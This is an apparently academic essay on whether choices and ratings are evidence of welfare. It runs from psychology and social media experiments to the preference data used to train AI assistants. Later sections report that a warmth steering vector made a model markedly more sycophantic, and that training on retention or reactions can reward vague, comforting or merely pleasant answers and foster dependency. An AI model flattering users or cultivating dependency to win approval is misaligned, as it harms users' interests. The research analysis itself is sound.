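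If they picked it because they remembered it as less painful overall, they had a false belief about it, so Hausman's condition about true beliefs failed. They had also just experienced both options, which people choosing a job or a medical treatment can rarely do.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether doctors could use this quirk of memory. The researchers randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a standard colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients who had the modified procedure reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 versus 2.5 out of 10) and remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 versus 4.9).

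It is less clear that the gentler ending changed what patients did. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of those who had the standard procedure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, their reason for having the procedure and what the doctor found.

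Patients' memories of the colonoscopy predicted whether they returned. Of those who ranked it as the least bad in a list of unpleasant experiences, 64% came back, compared with 45% of those who ranked it worst. The pain they had reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned. If people decide by what they remember, estimates of their suffering based on their decisions will reproduce the errors in their memories.

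In the 2003 trial, however, remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with the average level of pain, higher than its correlation with the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33). Its correlation with how long the pain had lasted was only 0.10. Patients' ratings were therefore decent evidence of how intense the pain was but poor evidence of its total amount.

Whether the longer procedure is worse for patients depends on whether we count how they feel during it or how they remember it. Kahneman's measure of objective happiness adds up how people feel from moment to moment, so on that measure extra minutes of discomfort can only make the procedure itself worse. This seems right, since forty minutes of agony are bad for someone even if they later remember them as ten. But memories also affect people's welfare. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy with horror may dread the next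 one for weeks, or skip it and miss the chance to catch a cancer early.

Dread also consists of unpleasant moments, so the disagreement is partly about how long to keep counting. Mina does better than Nils if we count only the morning of the procedure, but Nils may do better, even by Kahneman's method, if we count the next five years. The moments therefore seem to be the better measure, as long as we include later ones.

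A researcher could also show patients the pain records of both procedures before asking which they would prefer. Someone who sees that the longer one involves more pain, and still wants it because they would remember it as less painful, isn't mistaken about the facts.

### What people would choose and what they expect to make them happier

People can also choose something while expecting to be less happy with it. To study how often this happens, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) asked 2,699 people about imaginary decisions. The participants were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Most participants said both which job they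 would choose and which would give them a happier life, though some versions of the survey asked about life satisfaction or day-to-day happiness instead.

On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time, and most of the disagreements went in the same direction. Of the Denver patients who answered both questions about the jobs, 12% chose the money although they expected to be happier with more sleep, while only 1% did the opposite. Of the people who chose sleep, 98% expected it to make them happier, compared with 71% of the people who chose money. The same tendency appeared in all seven scenarios in which one option offered more money. A choice that gives up money is therefore better evidence of which option someone expects to make them happier than a choice that gains it.

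People made their choices and their forecasts with the same information, so misjudging what would make them happy can't explain the disagreements between the two. The survey instead tests whether people aim at their own welfare when they choose, at least if welfare is happiness.

The Cornell students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped most to predict their choices once the researchers controlled for expected happiness. Expected happiness was still by far the best predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in choices by itself, and adding the eleven other aspects raised this only to 41%.

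A student who picks an option for their family's happiness is at least partly seeking other people's good. But purpose and control are plausibly good for the student, so a student who chooses them over happiness may meet all of Hausman's conditions. Whether that choice counts as a sacrifice depends on the theory of welfare, which we can't get from the survey.

When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students, only 7% said that any mismatch between their choices and their forecasts was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. Some psychologists would still call these choices mistakes, and the students' own judgment doesn't settle the question. The researchers also asked some participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases the answer differed from what they thought they would choose. This could be a sign of weak will. But other aspects of life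 still helped to predict choices after the researchers excluded these cases, so weak will isn't the whole explanation.

Agreement also varied widely between decisions around the 83% average. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% of those who expected one to make them happier chose the other. When they chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 38% went against their expected happiness, and nearly all of these picked the practical career. The researchers had designed this scenario and three others to resemble decisions that students considered important, and expected happiness predicted choices relatively poorly in these four. Choices may therefore be least reliable as evidence of expected happiness when the decision is important.

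Agreement also depends on which options people face. Some of the Denver patients chose three times between a comfortable income and a career that would make them famous after their deaths, with a different income each time. On average, 12% gave conflicting answers at a given income, but 22% did so for at least one of the three. These figures exclude people who found the income less attractive when it was higher. Someone who cares about more than happiness will still give matching answers when one option is much better in every respect, so a match doesn't show that happiness is all they care about.

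The 83% figure measures how often people's choices agree with their forecasts of their own happiness, not how often they choose what makes them happier. Suppose a firm offers Lars a job in a distant city. If he wrongly thinks he will love the city, he will take the job and forecast that he will be happy there. His two answers agree because they rest on the same false belief. Researchers would have to ask him again after he moved to find out whether he was right.

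### Where medical students want to train

Imaginary choices have no consequences, so people may answer carelessly. Benjamin and the same co-authors later studied one of the most important decisions in a doctor's career (*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, 2014). American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they want to train as residents, and a national matching system uses the rankings to assign them. The system gives students almost no reason to rank dishonestly, and they have months to gather information and advice. They are probably about as well informed as people ever are when making a big decision, so if their choices still differ from their forecasts of happiness, ignorance of the options is a less likely explanation.

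The researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after they submitted their rankings. The students listed their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 for how happy they expected to be on a typical day there, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where it would put them on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. They also rated each programme on nine features. The researchers estimated how much weight each feature had in the students' choices and in their forecasts. The table gives the weights for five of the features.

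| Feature of the programme | Choice | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Future career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If two programmes differ only in prestige, by 10 points out of 100, the weight of 2.5 means that the odds of a student ranking the more prestigious one higher are exp(0.1 × 2.5), or about 1.3 to 1. The ratio of two weights shows how students trade one feature against another. In their choices, a point of prestige was worth about 1.6 points of social life (2.5/1.6). It was worth about a quarter of a point in their forecasts of life satisfaction and nothing in their forecasts of daily happiness.

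Students might accept a few miserable years at a famous hospital to be happier later. To check this, the researchers asked them to forecast their happiness in four periods covering the rest of their lives. The researchers then combined these forecasts, giving each period the weight that best predicted the students' choices. Even so, prestige had a weight of only 0.3 in the combined forecast. So the happiness students expected later in life doesn't explain why they wanted prestige. They may have valued it for its own sake, or competed for it without asking what it would do for them.

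The result for the partner's wishes is easier to interpret. Students gave those wishes much more weight when choosing than when forecasting their own happiness, which suggests that many were sacrificing some happiness for their partner. To that extent, their rankings are evidence about two people's welfare. An economist who treated them as evidence about only the student's welfare would make the same error as with Anna's bid for the Rotterdam crossing.

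Choices and forecasts still often agreed on which of two programmes was better. This is possible because a programme that is better in every respect comes out ahead whatever the weights are. The weights matter when one programme has the better name and the other the better social life. An economist can therefore find that choices and happiness usually point the same way and still be badly wrong about how much prestige contributes to happiness. (Only about 18% of the students invited to take the survey completed it, so the exact weights may not hold for medical students in general.)

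### Paying people to leave social media

People's forecasts of their own happiness can be wrong, so some researchers have changed what people do and measured how they feel afterwards. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median user asked for about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of willing users to deactivate and compared them with similar users who kept their accounts.

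The people who left Facebook became slightly happier. Their scores on an index of well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations relative to the others, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 54th if the scores are normally distributed. Yet a typical user asked for $100 to give up Facebook for a month, even though using it slightly lowered well-being by the survey's measure.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. It ran two experiments before the 2020 presidential election, one for each platform. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who deactivated Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 for those who deactivated Instagram, compared with people who deactivated the same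 platform for only the first of those weeks. Either improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* reports that the study had over 35,000 participants and that the benefits were 15% to 22% of those of an average psychological intervention. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the pattern may not replicate.

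People who demand $100 to give up Facebook, even though it makes them slightly less happy, may be mistaken about how it affects them. A small daily effect on mood is hard to notice, and people may take their habit of checking Facebook as evidence that they enjoy it. In the 2019 study, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook valued it less afterwards than those who had stayed on, as we would expect if some of them had learned that they could do without it. But they still wanted a substantial payment to stay off it, so either the experience corrected only part of the mistake or much of the original price didn't come from a mistake.

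People also use Facebook for reasons other than feeling good, such as following the news, selling a sofa, or seeing photographs of a grandchild. The 2019 study found that people who left Facebook knew less about current events. Someone who gets a little more anxious from reading about the election may think being informed is worth it, as Benjamin's medical students seemed to think prestige was.

The well-being measures could also be misleading. Participants knew whether they had left Facebook, and those who gave it up for a month may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. A few weeks are too short to show what happens to friendships that people mostly keep up online. The weeks before a bitter election may also be an unusually good time to stay away.

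Researchers could choose between these explanations more easily if they compared the price each person asked with the effect on that person. An experiment gives only average effects, and the averages here leave out the people who valued the platforms most. The 2019 experiment, for instance, randomised only users who would accept about $100 or less to leave Facebook. It excluded anyone who would have refused $500, perhaps because Facebook is their only contact with other people who have a rare disease. The users who were willing to leave gained a little on average, which is good evidence that their reluctance to leave was a weak guide to their mood. It is much weaker evidence about the people who wouldn't leave for that amount.

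### Users who would prefer that a platform did not exist

A person who asks for $100 to leave Facebook does so partly because their friends are still there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. On average, users asked for $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

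The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would include most students at the same university. The average user would now pay $28 to have this happen for TikTok and $10 for Instagram, even though they would lose their own account too. More than half of each platform's users said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

These answers are consistent. Suppose everyone on Olga's course arranges parties through Instagram. If she alone deletes her account, she misses the parties, but if everyone does, they will find another way to arrange them and she will no longer have to spend her evenings looking at other people's holiday photos. Even if she is perfectly informed, judges her own good well, and thinks only of herself, she will still keep her account.

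Olga's choice is then good evidence that having an account is better for her than being the only one without it. It isn't evidence that she is better off than if Instagram had never existed, because she didn't have that option. An observer could wrongly draw that conclusion even if Olga made no mistake, just as an observer could wrongly infer from each worker's wish for a raise that they would all gain much if everyone got one. Usage data from millions of people like Olga would not correct the observer's mistake, since each of them faces the same two options.

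Bursztyn and colleagues compared two kinds of preference and did not measure whether students were happier after a mass deactivation. The experiments that paid individuals to leave Facebook and Instagram didn't measure this either, because most of the participants' friends stayed. If missing out made some participants less happy, a platform's disappearance could improve their mood by more than those experiments suggest. But people who leave alone can still hear news from friends who use the platform, and they would lose that if everyone left.

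## What the preference data used to train AI systems record

Researchers who pay people to leave Facebook can ask them a month later how they feel. AI developers rarely have a similar follow-up for the preference data they train on. To treat the data as evidence of welfare, they have to assume that the people who produced them knew the facts, judged well and were considering their own good. How plausible this is depends on the kind of data. The table describes the typical case for four common kinds.

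| Data | Who judges | For whose sake | What they know | What may distort their judgment | When they judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | An annotator, usually not the person who asked | The person who asked, or the developer | Both answers, but little about the person who asked | Haste, or a wish to match the guidelines | Minutes after reading the answers |
| Thumbs up or down | The user | Mostly their own | Their own situation, but usually only one answer | A pleasant tone | Seconds or minutes after the answer |
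| Usage and retention | The user, by staying or leaving | Mostly their own | What using the assistant has been like | Habit | Over days or months |
| Survey statements | A member of the public | Their own and other people's | General impressions of AI | Forgetting what they would have to give up | Apart from any particular answer |

### Comparisons as testimony

Suppose Petra asks an AI assistant how to tell her flatmate that she is moving out. Weeks later Quentin, a paid annotator in another country, reads her request with two possible answers and marks one as better. The preference data record Quentin's choice, although Petra is the one who has to live with her flatmate until she leaves.

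If Quentin chose for his own benefit, his choice would mainly show which answer he thought would keep him in work. Hausman and McPherson's argument therefore doesn't apply to most annotators' comparisons. The constitutive view doesn't help either, since satisfying Quentin's preference isn't what makes Petra better off. On both views, his comparison can only be evidence about her welfare, and it is closer to testimony about someone else's good than to a choice made for his own.

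We believe testimony when we think the speaker knows the subject and is honestly answering our question. For annotators, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The annotator says that answer A is better for the user than answer B.
2. The annotator is honestly trying to say which answer is better for the user.
3. The annotator knows enough about the answers and the user's situation.
4. The annotator is a competent judge of what is good for someone in that situation.
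5. So A is probably better for the user than B.

This works even if Quentin doesn't care about Petra, as long as he answers honestly. But he has to judge what is good for a stranger, which is often harder than judging what is good for himself.

Whether annotators try to judge what is better for the user depends on what the developer asked them to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, providing independent evidence, and exercising authority as representatives of the public.

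When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in 2022, they used annotators to extend the researchers' own judgments. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A good annotator in this role reports what the researchers would have preferred, so the comparison is only as good a guide to Petra's interests as the researchers' judgment is. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classifies this as treating the annotators' judgments as evidence.

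Many instructions don't make clear what role annotators should take. OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks they could read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Quentin might apply company policy while another annotator imagines being Petra. A developer who adds up their votes would then be combining answers to different questions.

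Annotators could have the authority to make a decision without being right about Petra. A representative group, for example, might legitimately decide whether an assistant should take sides in political disputes. But that authority wouldn't make the group's decision better evidence of anyone's welfare, just as a government's deference to its citizens doesn't make their choices better evidence of their welfare.

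### What annotators know about the user

Some developers publish their annotation guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia collected from more than 6,400 annotators. The annotators judged answers to requests that other people had sent to chatbots. They rated each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then chose the better one. They could search the web to check facts, and those who judged scientific or programming questions needed a relevant degree or work experience.

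An annotator may therefore know better than the user whether an answer is correct. But annotators see only the conversation. If Petra's flatmate has just lost her job and Petra hasn't mentioned it, Quentin can't take it into account.

The annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, including questions about what to do when feeling depressed or suicidal. This rule seems sensible for people without the right qualifications, but it leaves the dataset without judgments on many of the questions where a good answer matters most to someone's welfare. A reward model trained on this dataset will still score answers to those questions by extrapolating from other requests.

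Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five annotators compare two recipes for preserving beans. Four prefer the second, with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the fifth gives −3 because she knows that the second recipe's cooking time is too short to prevent botulism. The procedure discards her judgment and records a preference of 2 for the dangerous recipe. It would also discard a careless annotator's mistake, which is presumably much more common. The researchers acknowledge that this filtering partly explains the high agreement in the final dataset (0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the annotators were right.

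Annotators also need enough time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes guidelines under which 16 annotators read two research reports in full, noted what the request required, and spent 10 to 15 minutes on an average pair. The researchers flagged any judgment made in under three minutes and collected it again. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), by contrast, participants earned $3 for completing a tutorial and comparing ten pairs of shorter answers, which gave them little reason to look anything up.

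Developers can also ask annotators which answers they themselves prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries talked to a model about something related to their values and chose answers according to their own opinions. This is closer to a choice made for one's own good than Quentin's comparison is. But these people talked to the model because they were paid to, so they may have had little at stake in the answer.

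### Users' reactions and corrections

A user who clicks thumbs up or down is usually the person the answer was for. But few users click either. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate of 1–3%, and those who click may differ from those who don't.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions can show which of two versions of an answer helps more users, even when the share of positive reactions is far from the share of users helped. Suppose an answer helps 700 of 1,000 users, 1% of the users it helps click thumbs up, and 3% of the others click thumbs down. The developer gets 7 thumbs up and 9 thumbs down, so only 44% of the reactions are positive. If a new version helps 800 users and people click at the same rates, the developer gets 8 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, so 57% are positive. The comparison is unreliable if the new version changes how readily people click,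 as a warmer tone might.

Users also rate responses before they know the results of using them. Petra may give the assistant a thumbs up for a message to her flatmate that she hasn't sent yet. Her click is evidence that the message looked good to her, and she knows her flatmate far better than Quentin does. But the developer would learn more from a second rating a week later.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether users would give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten updates of the researchers' system, the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The reactions also correlated with how long users stayed with the product. However, the researchers warn that a developer who relied on this reward model alone would mostly be rewarding a positive tone. The link with retention doesn't remove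 this worry, because people may love and return to an assistant that is pleasant to talk to, whether or not it is good for them.

Users sometimes write what is wrong with an answer, which is more informative than a click. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 such messages from real conversations and had two models revise the answers with and without the user's message. The larger model addressed the complaint 89% of the time with the message and 70% without it. The smaller model did so 53% of the time with the message and 26% without it.

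In some cases, a model's revision dealt with the user's complaint only if the model had read the user's message. An AI judge that saw the request and the revisions made with and without that message preferred the successful one in just 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The users had apparently noticed problems that an outside judge often missed, though human annotators might do better than this judge.

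These figures from real conversations are shaky because another AI model decided whether each revision addressed the complaint, and it agreed only slightly with a human checker (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in answers, for example by swapping cause and effect. For these planted errors, the agreement with human checkers was 0.81, and the judge still failed to prefer the corrected answer in 45% of the larger model's relevant cases.

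The researchers used only the 48% of users' messages that an AI model thought should apply to anyone asking the same question. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then added that it should be vegan, for example, they would exclude the second message. This makes sense for training one assistant for everybody, but the excluded message is excellent evidence of what is good for that user, because she knows what she eats and an annotator doesn't.

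It is less clear how well developers can train on such messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that using the messages' content improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that earlier results looked disappointing because AI judges missed real improvements. Their experiments make this plausible but didn't include training a model on the messages.

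### Usage and retention

People who keep using an assistant for months have had time to find out whether its advice works, which an annotator or a first-time user can't know. Retention data therefore reflect more experience of the advice's results than the other three kinds of data do, but they are harder to interpret because people stop using an assistant for good reasons as well as bad ones.

Suppose Rosa and Samir both ask an assistant for help managing their debts. Rosa gets a workable plan, pays off what she owes and has no reason to return. Samir gets a vague and comforting answer, so he is still in debt and comes back every week. A developer who trains on retention will reward the answer Samir got. For a tool that people need every day, though, such as a programming assistant, leaving is much more likely to mean that the tool didn't help.

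Records of behaviour within a conversation have a similar problem. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* reports that users' behaviour varies widely and depends heavily on the length of the answer, partly because people have to scroll to read a long one. A developer who took scrolling as a sign of interest would end up rewarding longer answers.

### What people say they want and what they reward

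Survey respondents say what they want without seeing an AI's answer, so a pleasant answer can't sway them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked to instruct an AI system how to behave. The most common request was truthfulness (49%), followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

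These requests are not quite preferences about the respondents' own lives, because the survey asked for core principles that the AI should always follow, and many people answered as if they were making rules for everyone. One wrote "Don't help terrorists", which was presumably meant to apply to other people's conversations. A request for truthfulness also doesn't rank options, so it doesn't show whether the person would accept a slower, colder or less certain answer to get a true one.

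People also meant different things by "truthfulness". Some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted facts even when they were unpopular. A single assistant can't easily satisfy all of them when experts agree on something that many people reject.

The responses come from PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023. Respondents wrote about 40 words each, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the results as what was at the top of people's minds, so the 49% is not the share of people who care about truth. When the same people rated how important various qualities were to them, they gave "factual and informative" answers an average of 89 out of 100.

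PRISM also records how participants rated models' answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses these ratings to compare what participants said in the survey with the answers they rated highly. After the survey, participants held a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same request, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

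The researchers measured twelve features of each answer and estimated a weight for each:

rating = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + adjustments for the conversation, the model and the answer's position

Adjusting for the conversation means that the weights come from comparing answers to the same request by the same person. Each weight is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. The table gives half of the weights.

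| Feature of the answer | Weight | Did the survey ask about a matching quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Similarity to the request | +3.69 | Yes, helpfulness and relevance |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes, good writing |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 | Yes, safety |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | No |

Length had the largest weight, although nobody had asked participants how much they cared about it. This may not be a bias, since the median answer was only 57 words long and many were probably too short. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones. The researchers' method missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher. Current assistants can write much longer answers, and people may not reward extra length in the same way once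 answers are long.

The weight on refusals is ambiguous in the same way. The estimate covers both refusals to answer harmless questions, which waste the user's time, and refusals to guess when the model lacks the information to answer, which may be good for the user.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They let each weight depend on the participant's stated priorities:

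weight = usual weight + γ × stated importance

If people reward what they say they care about, γ should be positive. The researchers estimated γ for seven qualities and averaged the results. The average was 0.00 when they measured the qualities by features of the text, and 0.85 (standard error 0.23) when they used other participants' impressions of the model that had written the answer.

The text features were often poor measures of the qualities. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, which doesn't test whether an answer is true. This count had almost no relation to participants' own impressions of how factual an answer was. The 0.00 therefore doesn't show that people misreport their priorities. The 0.85 suggests that they report them with some accuracy, since people who cared relatively more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to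 models that others had found strong in it. When the researchers matched each priority with impressions of a different quality, the average effect was about zero, so the result wasn't just due to good models seeming good at everything.

But participants judged how factual an answer seemed, and they also tended to find longer answers more factual. Someone who sincerely values truth could therefore reward whichever answer seemed most truthful and still regularly pick the longer answer over the more accurate one. Researchers would have to check the facts to rule this out, and neither of these measures included such a check.

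People's specific requests better predicted how they judged individual features of an answer. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave length. A developer who wants to know how long a person likes answers to be should therefore ask about length rather than helpfulness.

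### Whether raters notice errors

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. They identified 12 responses with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics tested the model until it invented something, while another dismissed accurate answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. The sample is too small to estimate how often raters miss errors, and the models are old, but these examples show how much a rater's judgment of accuracy depends on what they already know.

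Confident wording can make errors harder to notice. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Yet in the survey, many people asked for an AI that admits when it is uncertain.

More recent studies have found that other aspects of presentation also sway raters. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and overlooked factual errors in dense answers. They were also more satisfied with answers that had more references, even when the quality of the answer was questionable. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants assessed a human's and an AI system's comments on ableist language. They agreed with the two about equally often when judging sentence by sentence, but when asked which they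 preferred overall, 44% chose the AI and 23% the human. The researchers attribute this preference to the AI's style and structure. Overall comparisons may therefore give more weight to presentation than sentence-by-sentence judgments do.

Raters may also miss errors because correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to underreport errors. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall. People who volunteer to rate AI answers may like AI more than most, so this could matter for how developers recruit raters.

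*Label Over Logic?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that developers can identify mistaken judgments by asking raters how sure they are. Participants assessed online comments, some of which contained logical fallacies. The fallacies affected participants' ratings of the comments' logic much more than their confidence. In the control condition, they were less confident about fallacious comments. When a label attributed the comment to a human, an AI or both, participants' confidence was no longer significantly lower for the fallacious ones.

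## Trials that measure both liking for an AI system and well-being

Raters judge an AI system's answers within minutes, so their judgments can't show how its users are doing weeks later. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning people to different systems, then measuring both how much they like their system and their well-being. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the systems.

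Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report one of the most detailed trials of this kind in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults, matched to the UK population in age, gender and race, to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants got a relationship-seeking version, which joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in the user as a friend would. Others got a relationship-avoiding version, which was formal and impersonal.

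The researchers made these versions with a steering vector. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues took pairs of warm and cold answers to the same requests and used them to train another list of numbers, v. Adding v to the model's own numbers at one layer makes warm answers more probable, and subtracting it makes cold ones more probable:

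steered numbers = original numbers + λ × v

The multiplier λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. Participants got a model with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers used steering because users can override a written instruction to be warm or cold, although such an instruction would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models with only written instructions moved by about four points.

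The vector also made the model more sycophantic. At doses slightly beyond those in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. In a companion study, 1,506 other people had one session with the model and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

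### Ratings over four weeks

After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones.

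Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. The shrinking gap supports this. But people still found the warm versions more engaging in the last week, so a developer choosing the more engaging model would have picked a warm one even after waiting a month. The early ratings mainly exaggerate the value of warmth, which matters when a developer has to weigh it against something else, such as accuracy.

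Ratings of appeal peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version, perhaps because its emotional displays and claims of lived experience put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies released from 2023 to 2025, and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28.

Over the month, participants did not rate the warm versions significantly more helpful than the cold ones (difference 0.22 points, 95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29), and this difference didn't change significantly with time. A developer who asked these participants how engaging and how helpful the same conversations were would therefore have found a clear preference on engagement but none on helpfulness.

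### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or continue with it. People usually want what they like, but a gambler, for example, can feel a stronger urge to play while enjoying it less. Preference data drawn from choices and usage mostly reflect what people want, so when wanting and liking differ, the data stop being good evidence even of what people enjoy.

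Kirk and colleagues think they saw the beginnings of such a split. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher (out of 100) with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose over the month in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood by the model.

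At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Among people who had only one session, the model's warmth made no significant difference to this rating a month later.

Sadness at the end of a conversation is ambiguous evidence, though, because people can be sad to stop something that was good for them, such as a holiday, or something harmful, such as gambling. The rise in separation distress also came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the model altogether. Because the researchers fixed the number of conversations, participants couldn't show that they wanted more by having more.

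The closest thing to a behavioural measure was an optional goodbye at the end of the study, which took extra time. Of the participants who had talked to the model for a month, 44% said goodbye, and on average the rate did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this difference may partly reflect who signs up for a month of daily conversations with an AI.

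Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting had increased while liking had decreased, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. But if liking and wanting had moved up or down at random, about 25% of people would have fallen into this group. The comparison between the versions is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with the warm versions than with the cold ones, though this result is suggestive at best (p = 0.025, one-sided test).

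The increased demand for AI companionship is better evidence that using a system changes what people want, and another trial also supports this. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with OpenAI, reports on 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. (People could choose both.) Among people randomly assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%, but it did not rise among those assigned non-personal topics.

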